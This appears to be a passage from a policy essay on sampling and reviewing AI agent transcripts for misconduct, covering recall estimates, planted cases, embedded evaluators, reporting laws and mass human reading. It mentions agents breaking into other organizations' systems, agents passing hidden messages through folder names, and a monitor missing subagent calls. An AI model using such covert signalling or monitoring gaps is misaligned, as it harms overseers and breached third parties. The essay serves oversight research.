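Suppose a developer produces a million transcripts a month, distributed as in the invented example, and can read 6,000 of them. At ten an hour, reading them takes 600 hours a month, which is full-time work for about four people. Those 6,000 transcripts are nearly 30 times as many as Anthropic's internal monitoring has sent to researchers, which is about 50 runs a week.

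The table shows one reasonable way to divide the reading. It assumes that reviewers recognize 80% of the cases they read.

| Type of reading | Reads | Which transcripts | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 4,000 | The most suspicious, read daily | 26 |
| Weighted audit sample | 1,000 | 600 at random from ranks 4,001 to 10,000, and 400 from ranks 10,001 to 50,000 | 4 |
| Random sample | 500 | Any of the month's runs, whatever their score | 0.04 |
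| Second readings | 500 | Everything a first reader flagged, then random transcripts that first readers rejected | 0.6 |

This would find about 30 of the month's 100 cases. Using all 6,000 reads on the top of the queue would find about 38, so the developer would miss about eight more cases a month because of the checks.

The weighted audit sample estimates the cost of finding another case. If reviewers recognize four cases in 600 random transcripts from just below the cutoff for human review, finding another there would take about 15 hours, or $750. Under the marginal rule, the developer should read further if another case is worth more than that. Sampling the whole month at a uniform rate would give almost no information about this cost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the problem with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. An ordinary sample of 100 contains about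 two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The **random sample** will rarely contain a case, but it is good for measuring common problems, such as missing logs. The developer should draw it from billing or server records, then check whether each run has a complete transcript. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident, they estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues add that in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, the recorded commands and results did not reliably match what the agents had done.

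Second readings remove false alarms and give a rough idea of how many cases the first readers dismiss. If about 50 of the 500 second readings go to flagged transcripts, the other 450 cover about 11% of the transcripts that first readers rejected. Over a year, those 450 readings a month would find about 7 of the 77 cases that first readers had dismissed from the top of the queue. The developer can measure the recognition rate more precisely by adding 30 planted cases a month to the reading pile. This would take three more hours a month and, after a year, give the rate to within about 4 percentage points.

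This table shows how much the protocol could establish, if agents and monitors stayed the same all year. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | After one month | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| What does the next find just below the reading line cost? | 6 to 55 hours | 12 to 21 hours |
| If 10% of runs lack a usable log, how precise is the estimate? | Within 2.6 points | Within 0.8 points |
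| If the random sample contains no cases, how many could there be? | About 6,000 | About 500 a month |
| If one kind of misconduct occurs once a month, what is the chance of having found it? | 30% | 99% |

The last row assumes that the review catches 30% of cases of every kind and that its misses are independent. If the monitor can't detect some kind of case, the chance of catching one would stay close to zero all year.

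The protocol cannot support a useful claim about overall recall. True recall is about 30%, but if the random sample contains no cases, the developer cannot rule out recall as low as 0.5%. The developer also cannot say that nothing severe happened. It can report how many transcripts people read, what they found, how many planted cases they caught, and how much more review it would probably take to find another case.

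The developer should also decide beforehand which results would change the plan. For example, it could commit to reading 4,000 more top-ranked transcripts the next month if finds just below the cutoff cost less than $2,000 each. In this example they cost about $780 each on average, so reading 6,000 transcripts would be enough only if a find were worth less than about $780.

### What changes without an opponent or a judge

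Most of what makes a legal review defensible also applies to reviewing agent logs. Proportionality applies too, because the marginal rule is a way of weighing burden against benefit.

In a lawsuit, though, the party that wants the documents argues for the benefit of searching and the party that has to search argues about the burden, while a developer weighs both itself. It pays for all the reading, but much of the harm may fall on others, as it did when AI models broke into other organizations' systems. A developer that counted only its own losses might value finding such an incident at $10,000 and stop after the 10,000 top-ranked transcripts. If including the victims' losses raised that value to $200,000, it should have read the next 40,000 too.

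A developer reviewing its own agent logs has no outside opponent to point out that a search left out a server or that a sample was too small, and no judge to order more reading over its objection. It can also lower its standard after a bad month without telling anyone.

### Embedded evaluators as a substitute

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its own risk staff's. Charnock and colleagues want them to check whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behavior, and whether those flags reach a reviewer in time to prevent harm.

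Early assessments found problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found that it missed all calls by subagents (agents that other agents start). But this work takes a lot of time and money. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident and needed six. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages between agents, using AI tools that cost roughly $400,000 and that they found unreliable in many cases.

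Companies have since offered longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the right to say whether redactions affected its findings. The terms of an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), allowed Anthropic to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

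OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI names four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce describes the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

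Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

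One part of the program comes close to checking what a review missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample transcripts from the run and set its own priorities within the agreed scope. This gives it more control than the opposing side usually has in a lawsuit, where the party that holds the documents draws the sample.

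An evaluator still can't order a company to do anything. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government body. Only a government body that could demand more review would resemble a judge.

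Cotra (2026) objects on different grounds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. This seems right for claims about whether a model would try to seize control. Log review is easier to audit, because an evaluator can check how many transcripts people read, how they drew the sample, and how many planted cases they caught.

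However, the claim has to be one that reading transcripts can support. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence, one of which is that models never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Reading a sample of transcripts can't show that something never happened. An evaluator could instead test a narrower claim, for example that the review catches at least 80% of certain kinds of planted subversion attempts.

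An evaluator could also take over drawing and reading the random sample, doing the second readings and writing the planted cases. These are the parts of the monthly protocol where a developer has the most reason to be lenient with itself. The reading would take about 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job.

### Reporting laws

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents give little guidance on how hard to look for them. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about the incident. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, so this kind of deadline would have started about seven months after the event.

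A deadline for reporting incidents does not require a company to look for them, and it can even discourage looking, because a company that reads more logs has more incidents to report. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt notice when a model gets around security controls. That requirement would leave the same gap unless the law also covered the search for incidents.

Two provisions come closer to covering log review, though neither sets an amount. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 also requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. A law could let each company decide how much to review but require it to disclose when it reviews very little.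 The company would report the number of runs, the share with complete logs, the number that people read, and the results of random samples and planted cases.

### Paying many people to read

In 2026, participants in an online forum debated a proposal for a new organization that would initially pay about 100 people to read anonymized transcripts flagged by a monitor. The proposer estimated that 1,000 readers, at $5 million a month, could review everything flagged in a leading company's training runs and catch about 15 serious incidents a month, even on pessimistic assumptions.

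Supporters argued that human readers would notice things monitors miss, especially strange behavior nobody had thought to look for. Since monitors would still run, adding readers could only increase the number of incidents found. Supporters also thought the work would not need scarce safety researchers, and one suggested paying readers a bonus for finding severe incidents.

Critics worried that the transcripts would expose private data and companies' training methods. Supporters replied that readers could see redacted excerpts, with no one person seeing everything. Another objection was that fixing visible failures would favor models that fail less visibly. One reply was that this applies to any monitoring, and that without monitoring those failures would go unseen anyway. Participants also disagreed about whether readers would have recognized the Hugging Face incident in time. The agents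 had passed messages to each other through folder names, which looks suspicious in hindsight, but a reader might not have known to look for it.

The cost objection is more serious. One participant used an AI model to check the estimate, and the model's figure was at least six times higher, and possibly thousands of times higher, depending on the share of incidents the readers were supposed to catch. The original figures work out to about $333,000 per serious incident, so six times the cost would be $2 million. By the marginal rule, either price could be reasonable for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but not for minor rule-breaking.

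The estimate also depends on how fast people can read. It assumes 10 trillion tokens of transcripts a month, of which the monitor flags one in 1,000, leaving 10 billion tokens to read. If each person reads a million tokens a month, the work takes 10,000 people. The original estimate of 1,000 people is right only if software lets each person read 10 million tokens a month without missing more.

A weak monitor would undermine the plan. In the invented example, the top one in 1,000 transcripts contains only about 8 of the 100 cases, so a thousand people reading everything the monitor flagged would still miss at least 92% of the cases. Supporters described a monitor that rarely misses a case and raises very few false alarms. If such a monitor existed, a developer would need far fewer readers.

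Mass reading would be better used to measure what weak monitors miss. At the proposal's rate of pay, hiring 100 people for a month would cost $500,000 and provide about 16,000 hours of work, roughly the reading time needed to show 80% recall in the invented example. The proposer also suggested that readers might begin with random transcripts.
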